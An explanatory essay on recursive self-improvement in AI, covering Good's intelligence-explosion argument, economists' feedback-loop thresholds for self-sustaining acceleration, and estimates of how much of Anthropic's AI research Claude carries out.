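# Not yet superintelligent, but a step toward recursive self-improvement: which capability thresholds matter

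## How capable a system is, and whether its work improves its successors

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps make a better one, which is then more useful for making the next. Superintelligence is a level of ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* established the term's usual meaning, applies it to any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every cognitive domain. A system can contribute to recursive self-improvement without being superintelligent, and a superintelligent system need not contribute to it. People often confuse the two, probably because the oldest argument about self-improving machines begins with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything.

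For decades, self-improvement was a thought experiment. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that the leading models are now good enough at programming, mathematics, research and working coherently for long stretches to make it plausible, and that AI companies have started to pursue it. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, say the question matters to forecasters, who want to know whether to expect the rapid growth in capabilities of the past five years to accelerate.

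### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good published the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

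The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the steps that Good skipped:

1. A machine more intelligent than any human is better than any human at designing machines.
2. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans can design.
3. Humans designed it, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to that machine, and to the one after it.
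5. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

The "if" in the last step covers disasters, disinclination and active prevention, which Chalmers lists as things that could stop a capable system from using its capacity. For simplicity, Chalmers also treats intelligence as one quantity that can be compared across systems, but this fits present models badly because their abilities are very uneven.

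These steps of Good's argument rely only on an ultraintelligent machine's skill at designing machines, not on its ability to outdo humans at law, poetry and diplomacy. Ultraintelligence is therefore enough for a step of self-improvement (if nothing intervenes), but the argument doesn't show that it is necessary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, drew this conclusion in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he calls Good's condition "sufficient, but far more than necessary". He argues from evolution. Natural selection has no foresight and cannot write a computer science paper, yet it produced human intelligence through mutation, recombination and an enormous amount of search (10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms, on a naive estimate). Human engineers have far more insight but try far fewer designs. That leaves room for an AI that is less intelligent than human computer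 scientists but makes many more changes and uses each improvement in the search for the next. Natural selection lacked that last advantage, since it could not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan further mutations.

This is a loose argument about what is possible. Evolution puts a bound on how clever a designer has to be, but we can infer little from it about how much computation the search would take. Yudkowsky concedes that the evolutionary algorithms of 2013 used far too little computation to produce anything close to a spider, let alone a person.

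Yudkowsky's term for a system that begins improving itself from a low level of capability is "seed AI", which dates back at least to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as a general AI that rewrites its own source code without human help. It probably begins with minimal intelligence, below human level in most fields, and reaches human level or more only after many rounds of rewriting. The idea of starting low has held up much better than the idea of rewriting source code. Developers produce a language model by training it on data, and its knowledge is stored in billions of learned numbers rather than in lines of code that someone wrote. Improving one mostly means improving the training recipe and running it again, which produces a successor.

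### Why "unquestionably" is too strong

To get an explosion, Good needed to assume both that every machine can design a better one and that growing ability makes up for the growing difficulty of the next improvement. The first assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that one manages 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on forever. Every machine improves on the one before, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

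Yudkowsky calls the case in which this fails the "intelligence fizzle". If the easy discoveries are made first and most of the remaining search spaces are exponentially large, then millions of copies of John von Neumann get only logarithmically more done than one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) single out Good's sentence for the same reason in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They write that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input slows the loop. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort.

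That record comes from human researchers, though, who do not get smarter when their product improves. Yudkowsky relies on this difference, arguing that people could not reinvest the gains from agriculture or computing in faster neurons, whereas an AI could reinvest its gains in faster processing and better algorithms. He also points to human evolution, where *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to emerge from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to emerge from *Australopithecus*, but admits in a footnote that this is "incredibly oversimplified". Neither the industrial nor the fossil record settles how large the returns are when the researcher is also the product, and Good's argument cannot settle it because the question is empirical.

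### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Writers use the term in at least three ways, and the disagreements among them are often about words.

In its loosest use, "recursive self-improvement" covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues remark that this could include almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, since a smith uses a hammer to forge a better hammer. A narrower use requires the gains to compound, so that the improved system is better at producing the next improvement. The strictest common use comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that the company is "not there yet".

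Whether OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, is an example of recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) recounts that OpenAI presented the model, on its release in February 2026, as having helped to engineer itself. Early versions monitored and debugged the training process. This was recursive self-improvement on the loosest definition, but clearly not on Anthropic's. The compounding definition requires the finished model to have helped more with its successor than its predecessor had helped with it, and nobody can tell that from the announcement alone. An analysis on a Chinese business site, Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), uses a middle category. It describes a full loop in which a system finds a shortcoming, proposes a change, makes it, passes an independent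 evaluation and needs people less each round, and it classes every public case up to July 2026 as partial or weak.

The compounding sense of recursive self-improvement is the one worth keeping, because the loosest sense excludes almost nothing and the strictest excludes a future that many people worry about. In that future, which Anthropic describes, AI labs see compounding gains while humans still choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the evidence suggests that we are likely heading there, but does not call it full recursive self-improvement. The strict sense also doesn't require fast progress, since systems could design their successors without any human help and achieve a smaller gain each time.

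Cunningham and colleagues, a team of nine economists, prefer to set the term aside and define four others:

- A *feedback loop* exists when the outputs of a system today become its inputs tomorrow. AI has had such loops for a long time, and arguably so have most technologies.
- *R&D automatability* means that AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could reach this point and go on employing researchers, because of regulation or slow adoption.
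- *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power for training.
- An *intelligence explosion*, in their strict sense, means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

None of these guarantees the one below it. A loop can be too weak to matter much. AI could match human researchers and progress could still fail to keep accelerating because ideas get harder to find. Sustained acceleration requires a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms to raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent. The items also need not happen in this order, since progress can accelerate with a constant human staff without AI replacing that staff. An acceleration can also stop. The economists expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of model development until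 another part becomes the bottleneck. In September 2026 they roughly estimated that the loops were not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but appeared to be strengthening.

Chalmers takes an example from an early essay by Yudkowsky in which computer speed grows to infinity in finite time. The researchers are AIs that run on the computers they improve, and they need two years of their own working time to double the computers' speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers says that physics would stop the series at some point. Good and most other people use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a very rapid rise in intelligence.

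### Whose self?

None of these definitions specifies what is improving. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is, and ties the answer to where one draws the system's boundary and to the quality of whatever automatic signal replaces human judgment in a given task.

Whether Anthropic is an example of self-improvement depends on what counts as the system. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, while people supplied the goals and still reviewed code. A single Claude model does not improve itself by doing this, because it stays the same and the benefit goes to a later model. The company as a whole does improve itself, but companies did so long before they had language models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI labs grew two- to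 threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A lab that hires at this rate might well speed up even if its models contributed nothing.

In 2013, Yudkowsky contrasted two extremes on a related question. In one, a single AI improves mainly through changes it makes to itself and shares with no other project. In the other, nearly all the pressure on any one AI to improve comes from outside it, from a world economy of AIs and published research. The labs of 2026 fall somewhere between these extremes.

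One workable definition of the "self" is the series of Claude models (or GPT models), each of which helps to build the next. Staff and chips then count as outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues in effect use this definition when they ask whether progress would speed up with human labour and computing power held constant. Attribution is still difficult, because when a researcher and a model find an improvement together, someone has to work out how much of it would have happened without the model.

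### Four systems

The two properties separate cleanly once each combination has an example.

| | Its work does not improve its successors | Its work improves its successors |
|---|---|---|
| **Able at one narrow task** | A spam filter | A program that only speeds up the code for training AI models |
| **Able in most fields** | An assistant that drafts contracts, teaches chemistry and plans journeys, and that nobody uses for AI research | The same assistant, at work for the team that builds its successor |

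As it stands, the training-code program provides only a one-off gain. It makes training cheaper and the next model better, but the program itself stays the same. If its makers rebuild it on top of each new model, the better model also finds better speed-ups. The program then takes part in recursive self-improvement even though it cannot write a letter, at least until there are no more speed-ups to find in the code.

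Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, as Huxiu describes it, comes fairly close. The company's Gemini model generates candidate algorithms, automatic tests score them and an evolutionary search keeps the better ones; Google DeepMind has applied the method to data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. (Gemini is a broad model, so the fit is imperfect.)

A system can also be much better at this one task than at everything else. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a test in which it must make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world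 training speed-up. The comparison with the human still holds, and it shows superhuman performance in a model that, by Anthropic's own account, still had large gaps in judgment in choosing goals.

People tend to forget that an AI assistant could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and still improve no successor, because nobody put it to work on AI. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine *could* design better ones, but whether it does so depends on its owners and perhaps on the machine. One proposal would create such a case on purpose. Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard as arguing that if a lab says AI development should slow down and has the best model, it should make sure that its own organisation cannot use that model. Howard does not favour slowing down; he is arguing that such a lab should act consistently with what it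 says.

The leading models of late 2026 belong in the bottom right cell, but not at the extreme of either axis. They are capable in many fields but do not greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all of them, and they do much, but not all, of the work on their successors.

### The research cycle

Suppose a team at an AI lab suspects that its training runs waste computing power. It first has to choose this problem over a hundred others. It then forms a hypothesis, say that a fifth of the training text is so repetitive that leaving it out would do no harm. To test this, the team designs an experiment with two small models, one trained on everything and one on the reduced text, then writes the code and runs it. The two models score the same overall, but the second is worse at rare languages. The team has to judge whether this difference is real or noise, and decide whether to repeat the test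 at a larger size, change the filter or drop the idea. Then the cycle starts again. Anthropic's account is roughly that, in mid-2026, Claude could already match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, while people were still better at picking problems worth the effort, judging whether a result is reliable and knowing when to give up on an approach.

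## The condition under which one improvement leads to the next

Suppose Claude halves the time that the team with the wasteful training runs needs for a research cycle. The lab's next model then arrives sooner, or turns out better than it would have, but this is a one-time increase in speed. Progress keeps accelerating only if the better model speeds up the cycle again, and by enough to make up for the remaining ideas being harder once the team has used the easy ones.

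Two simple series show how much depends on that "enough". If the first improvement has a size of 1 and each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, the gains shrink, like those of the machines that stalled at 21 per cent, and their total approaches 2.5 but never passes it. If each improvement is instead 1.2 times as large as the one before, the gains are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on. The tenth follow-up is about six times as large as the original, and the total grows without limit. AI helps to build AI in both series, and the help is valuable even in the first, where it turns one unit of progress into two and a half.

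### Two feedback loops

To find the ratio for real AI research, Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the growth of technology in general. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it in this form:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency, or how little training computation a lab needs to reach a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026 the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700, so on this measure A rose 700-fold.
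- Ȧ ("A-dot") is the speed at which A is rising, which amounts to the pace of discovery.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ describes what extra researchers add. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect.
- β describes how fast ideas get harder to find, which they call fishing-out.

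Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ ÷ A^β. If staff is fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises. For instance, if β and λ are both 1, a lab that has doubled its efficiency needs twice the staff to keep improving by the same percentage each year. Diminishing returns to ideas here means that the lab still makes progress, but the same effort produces a smaller proportional gain.

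The equation already contains one loop, because today's efficiency affects how quickly efficiency improves. The loop's strength, s, is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when A rises by 1 per cent and nothing else changes. In Jones's equation, s equals 1 − β. Growth would accelerate by itself if s were above 1, but the economists report estimates below 1 from studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms.

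The second loop is the one that makes AI unusual. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, and a more capable model helps to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Let C stand for capability, which depends on A and on training compute (the computing power that goes into training the model). With training compute held fixed, the loop has two links:

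- c is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent.
- d is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when capability rises by 1 per cent.

The strength of a loop is the product of its links, and the strengths of the two loops add up. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration when

s + d × c > 1

To use invented numbers, if s is 0.2, c is 0.5 and d is 1, then s + cd is 0.7. Each 1 per cent of extra efficiency speeds up discovery by only 0.7 per cent, so the growth rate falls. If d is 1.8 instead, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises. If the total is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

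### Splitting the loop into three factors

The link d is hard to observe because it mixes together how good the model is, how much the lab uses it and how much extra effort helps. Cunningham and colleagues split d by introducing research effort (R), which combines human researchers, the computing power that runs AI researchers and the computing power for experiments. Capability adds to research effort, which leads to discoveries. If research effort rises by p per cent when capability rises by 1 per cent, then d equals λ × p, where λ now applies to research effort as a whole.

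Put this into the condition, subtract s from both sides and divide by 1 − s, which is β. (The last step works only if s is below 1, as the studies suggest.) The result is

(λ ÷ β) × p × c > 1

The first factor, λ ÷ β, is the return to research, usually written r. It compares what extra effort achieves with how quickly ideas run out. The whole left side corresponds to the ratio in the toy series, and equals 0.63 and 1.13 in the two invented cases above.

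With this form, we can estimate r from historical data without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency has grown by a steady percentage each year, then the growth in effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of ideas, and r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

### A scale for capability

The other two factors need a unit of capability. Single benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, make poor units because each covers a narrow band of difficulty. Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and strong models all score near 100 per cent on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to one scale, giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. It assumes that a score follows an S-shaped curve in capability minus difficulty, so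 a model scores 50 per cent when the two are equal. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared, because other models took several benchmarks and their scores link them.

The research group Epoch AI applies this method, with newer data, in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so only comparisons between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models came out about fourteen months apart, so one unit then represented rather less than a month of progress. According to Epoch AI, five units roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do it, that a model completes half the time.

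Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures a model's abilities. In their data, for example, several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. This matters for p because two models with the same index score could differ a good deal in how much they help with AI research, the only kind of ability relevant to this loop.

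### The estimate for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate c at about 6.5 by comparing models' index scores with their training compute. This value applies when capability is defined so that one index unit always stands for the same proportional change. Making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient then adds about 0.065 of a unit to the index.

For r they use 1. One estimate has algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, and they take research effort to be tripling too.

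If r is 1, the 0.065 of a unit gained from a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms has to raise research effort by at least 1 per cent, so a whole unit has to raise it by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured whether it did, so the economists look at a longer stretch. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 units more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 units is about 9 per cent a unit. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold rise over the same stretch. At 9 per cent a unit, the three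 factors multiply to about 0.6, the ratio in the first toy series.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the economists say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Engineers' labour is also only one input to research, so a lab whose engineers work four times as fast does not produce four times as much research. And the survey comes from the documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the uplift and the 16 units shouldn't strictly be combined.

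The opposite worry is that 9 per cent is an average, while the condition concerns the latest unit. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity doubled over the first 12 units and doubled again over the last four. The average is still 9 per cent, but the last four units were worth about 19 per cent each, well past the threshold. An average over 16 months or so of rapid change could easily fail to show that the return had crossed the threshold.

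The threshold is also less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the threshold varies a lot depending on which one is used. The table changes only this estimate and keeps their other inputs the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Research gain needed per index unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18 per cent |
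| 3-fold (their choice) | 1 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

If the highest estimate is right, 9 per cent is already enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year. That would lower r and raise the percentage needed.

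The inputs are of very uneven quality. The value of c is the best measured, but it assumes that better algorithms are as good as more chips at every scale. There is evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs. If so, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would gain less from them. The value of r combines a published estimate of algorithmic progress with an assumption about effort, partly because labs do not publish how they divide their research budgets. There is almost no direct evidence for the value of p.

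Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating p indirectly, from how a lab spends its money. If the lab spends sensibly, the share of its budget that goes to an input shows how much that input matters at the margin. Then p equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. A 2023 study implies that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. For p to reach the required 0.15, a lab would have to spend half its research budget on running AI if the number is 0.3, and all of it if the number is 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the actual share is still low, which supports their conclusion that labs were below the threshold, but the 2023 study predates most of the AI agents that do research today.

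The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is only weak evidence that labs have not crossed the threshold, because both figures are so uncertain. The economists call their calibration "very rough" and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calibration also predates METR's November 2026 report of signs of faster progress at Anthropic.

The calculation also leaves out money. Better models bring in more revenue or investment, which pays for the chips and data needed to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as further loops that add to the strength of the core loop, so a company's progress could accelerate even if improvements to its algorithms alone were not enough. These loops are slower because building data centres takes time.

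### Returns once AI does all the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in 2025 what would happen after AI had taken over AI research completely. If each 1 per cent gain in software efficiency then lets a lab run 1 per cent more AI researchers on the same chips, research effort also rises by 1 per cent. This makes p × c equal 1 by construction, so the outcome depends only on r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, even with millions of AI researchers. The same test appears in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*.

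Eth and Davidson argued that r could well be high enough for a "software intelligence explosion", a burst of progress from better software alone. A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) give newer estimates of r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the central values of those estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the averages across the subfields (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5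 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

That result depends on r staying at its current value for about nine doublings. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1 because of physical limits, but nobody knows how far off those limits are. The three estimates of r are also very uncertain, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes values below 1, at which progress would fizzle out.

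The estimated λ of 1.40 is a further reason for caution. It means that doubling the number of researchers much more than doubles the rate of discovery, which is the reverse of stepping on toes. The likelier explanation is that the estimate attributes to researchers some of the progress that came from computing power, which was growing rapidly in the same years, though AI researchers may really benefit that much from one another's work. Chan and colleagues raise such misattribution as a general problem with estimates of r. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, r would be 0.99, though this is only a rough check because λ and β come from the same statistical fit. Another reason for caution is that Ho and Whitfill measure research labour crudely, by counting papers' authors.

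Some errors bias the estimates in the other direction. Most estimates cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and ignore gains from later stages and better tools. They also assume that a smarter researcher is worth several ordinary ones, but one genius may do what no number of mediocre researchers could. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the evidence for increasing returns is suggestive but highly uncertain and that the data and models behind it are poor, and they recommend running experiments. It is equally uncertain whether AI researchers would run short of computing power for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data from four labs and got opposing answers.

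Eth and Davidson's question is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. A lab might be below the threshold in 2026 because AI adds too little to research effort, and cross it later with no change in r because AI has taken over more of the work.

### Crossing the line before it shows

If a lab did cross, would anyone notice? Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that they might not. His model resembles the mathematics of epidemics, where an infection spreads if each patient infects more than one other. He defines a reproduction number for improvements:

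reproduction number = gain × share that gets through ÷ hardening

The gain is how much a more capable AI could raise the productivity of later research. The share that gets through is the part of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, review and training. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the value that combines these three factors is above 1, and fades if it is below 1.

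This is nearly the same condition as before. If we measure capability by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, hardening is β, the gain that gets through is λ × p × c, and the reproduction number equals the three-factor product. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently arrived at a closely related threshold.

Burtsev's main addition is the delay before an improvement leads to better research. Someone has to test the improvement, train a model with it and put that model to work. In his model, this delay does not change where the line is, but it limits how fast improvements compound once a lab has crossed it. If a lab has a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the effect of a small improvement cannot double faster than about once every 1.9 years, however much effort the lab adds. On a chart of benchmark scores, this would be very hard to tell from ordinary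 progress.

It is just as easy to mistake faster progress for a self-amplifying loop. In Burtsev's model, extra staff or money makes progress faster without changing the reproduction number, because it speeds up discovery and the exhaustion of ideas equally. Burtsev concludes that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop has become self-amplifying.

In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet feedback still brings forward the arrival of AI with broad human-level competence by 2.7 years. In another, it rises slightly above 1 and drops back long before that point, and the arrival moves from 24 years away to about 13. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate different cases, not to forecast, and there are not yet data to establish their values. The simulations do show that progress can speed up substantially while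 the reproduction number stays below 1, and that a rise above 1 can be temporary because hardening can offset the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues point out, for example, that if the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, further improvements can at most double it.

Delay also determines how extreme an acceleration can get. In the standard equations, any faster-than-exponential growth of this type reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as continuous. Real feedback comes in rounds, and each round takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If a system starts with a capability of 10 and each round adds the square of its current capability, it goes to 110, then to 12,210, then to about 149 million. But if every round takes three months, capability is still finite on every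 date. It could reach infinity only if the rounds shrank quickly towards zero. Ord considers that highly unlikely, and Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. An intelligence explosion in the economists' strict sense is therefore best read as a sign that the equations no longer apply.

### What a test of a model cannot show

The share of useful results that reach the next model matters a great deal when setting a threshold. If a lab's gain divided by its hardening is 1.5, but only half of the AI's useful results reach the next model because reviewers are overworked, its reproduction number is 0.75. If the lab then reorganises its reviews so that 80 per cent get through, the number rises to 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, even though the model hasn't changed.

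Two labs with the same model, and therefore the same benchmark scores, can also be on opposite sides of the threshold if only one of them uses the model for AI research. The condition concerns the strength of a feedback loop that depends on an organisation's staff, chips, budget and procedures as well as its model, so testing a model alone cannot show where the threshold is.

The loop may extend beyond one organisation. Burtsev extends his model to several labs that learn from one another through papers, shared software and people who change jobs. If two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and each gains another 0.4 from the other, their combined number is 1.1. Neither lab would notice anything unusual if it counted only what its own models contributed.

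A low enough score on a test of a model still rules out a crossing through that model, because a model that cannot carry out any research task adds nothing to the loop. A high score shows only that the lab has one of the things the loop needs. To find out whether it has the others, Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also propose experiments inside the labs. In the most informative of these, a lab would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare what they achieve, but this is expensive. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, or with both. Chan and colleagues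 want policymakers to consider making the reporting mandatory, because most of the data exist only inside the companies.

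## How much of the research cycle the system carries out

There is almost no direct evidence of how much a better model adds to a lab's research effort. A rough substitute is to check which stages of the research cycle still need a person. If none do, the system meets Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement, even if it is bad at law or medicine.

A lab can speed up a good deal before it reaches that point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 for overlooking this. So it matters which stages people still do and how long those stages take.

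### What people still supply

The table shows roughly how the work was divided in mid-2026. It draws mainly on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which the companies describe their own research teams.

| Stage | What AI does | What a person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Very little | The problem, and the judgment that it is worth the effort |
| Choice of experiment | Proposes and designs experiments once it has a goal | A way to score success, and the choice among competing ideas |
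| Code | Writes most of it | Direction and review |
| Run | Watches runs and traces crashes | Corrections when the agent goes wrong |
| Reading of results | Draws charts and finds patterns across runs | The judgment of which results to trust and when to give up |
| Decision to ship | Checks code for bugs | The decision to scale up, pause or deploy |

Anthropic compares the stages to a career. A new employee fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now do the first two kinds of work but is still much worse than people at the third.

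One of Anthropic's examples of the second kind is a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of roughly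 $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Agents did much worse on a harder test. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had described in a paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These early results cover only one method, so they are limited evidence about research in general. Still, agents that can do the whole middle of the cycle on one problem may not get far on another.

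### Rating each task from 0 to 5

"The code" and "the run" are coarse categories, and each includes work that AI does well and work that it does badly. Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks using O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. Its entry for computer scientists is too vague for this purpose. The first task listed is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

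Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) gives a finer list of over sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Run", for instance, includes monitoring and fixing training runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that customers use stable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It also made finer divisions among tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a recipe for the later stages of training, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

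Each task has a rating for how far current AI automates it:

- **0, not used.** AI adds nothing.
- **1, marginal.** AI is occasionally handy for looking something up or polishing a text.
- **2, assists.** AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- **3, collaborates.** AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.
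- **4, leads.** AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.
- **5, autonomous.** AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

Some hypothetical cases illustrate the scale. If an agent watching a training run raises an alarm and an engineer decides what to do, the task is a 3. If the agent repairs the run and the engineer only approves the repair, it is a 4. If a team asks a model for ideas for the next experiment and then debates them in a meeting, choosing the experiment is a 1 or a 2. Anthropic's case of the crashing training jobs is fairly clearly a 4, because the engineer asked for a solution without saying how to find it.

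Epoch AI's ratings are its researchers' opinions, and it calls the method quite subjective. Nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up sharply. Some tasks may disappear, since AI systems doing research might not need to write one another memos. Future systems might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, so a list based on human work could miss what mattered.

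### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic applied the scale to itself in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As of August, Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development and at least "collaborated" on more than 90 per cent. It did none of the measured work autonomously. Most of the work was therefore rated exactly 3, meaning Claude did large chunks and a person made the decisions.

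The share of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work led by Claude rose steeply to 26 per cent. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts it at under 1 per cent in February, while *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL, puts it at 1 per cent in March.

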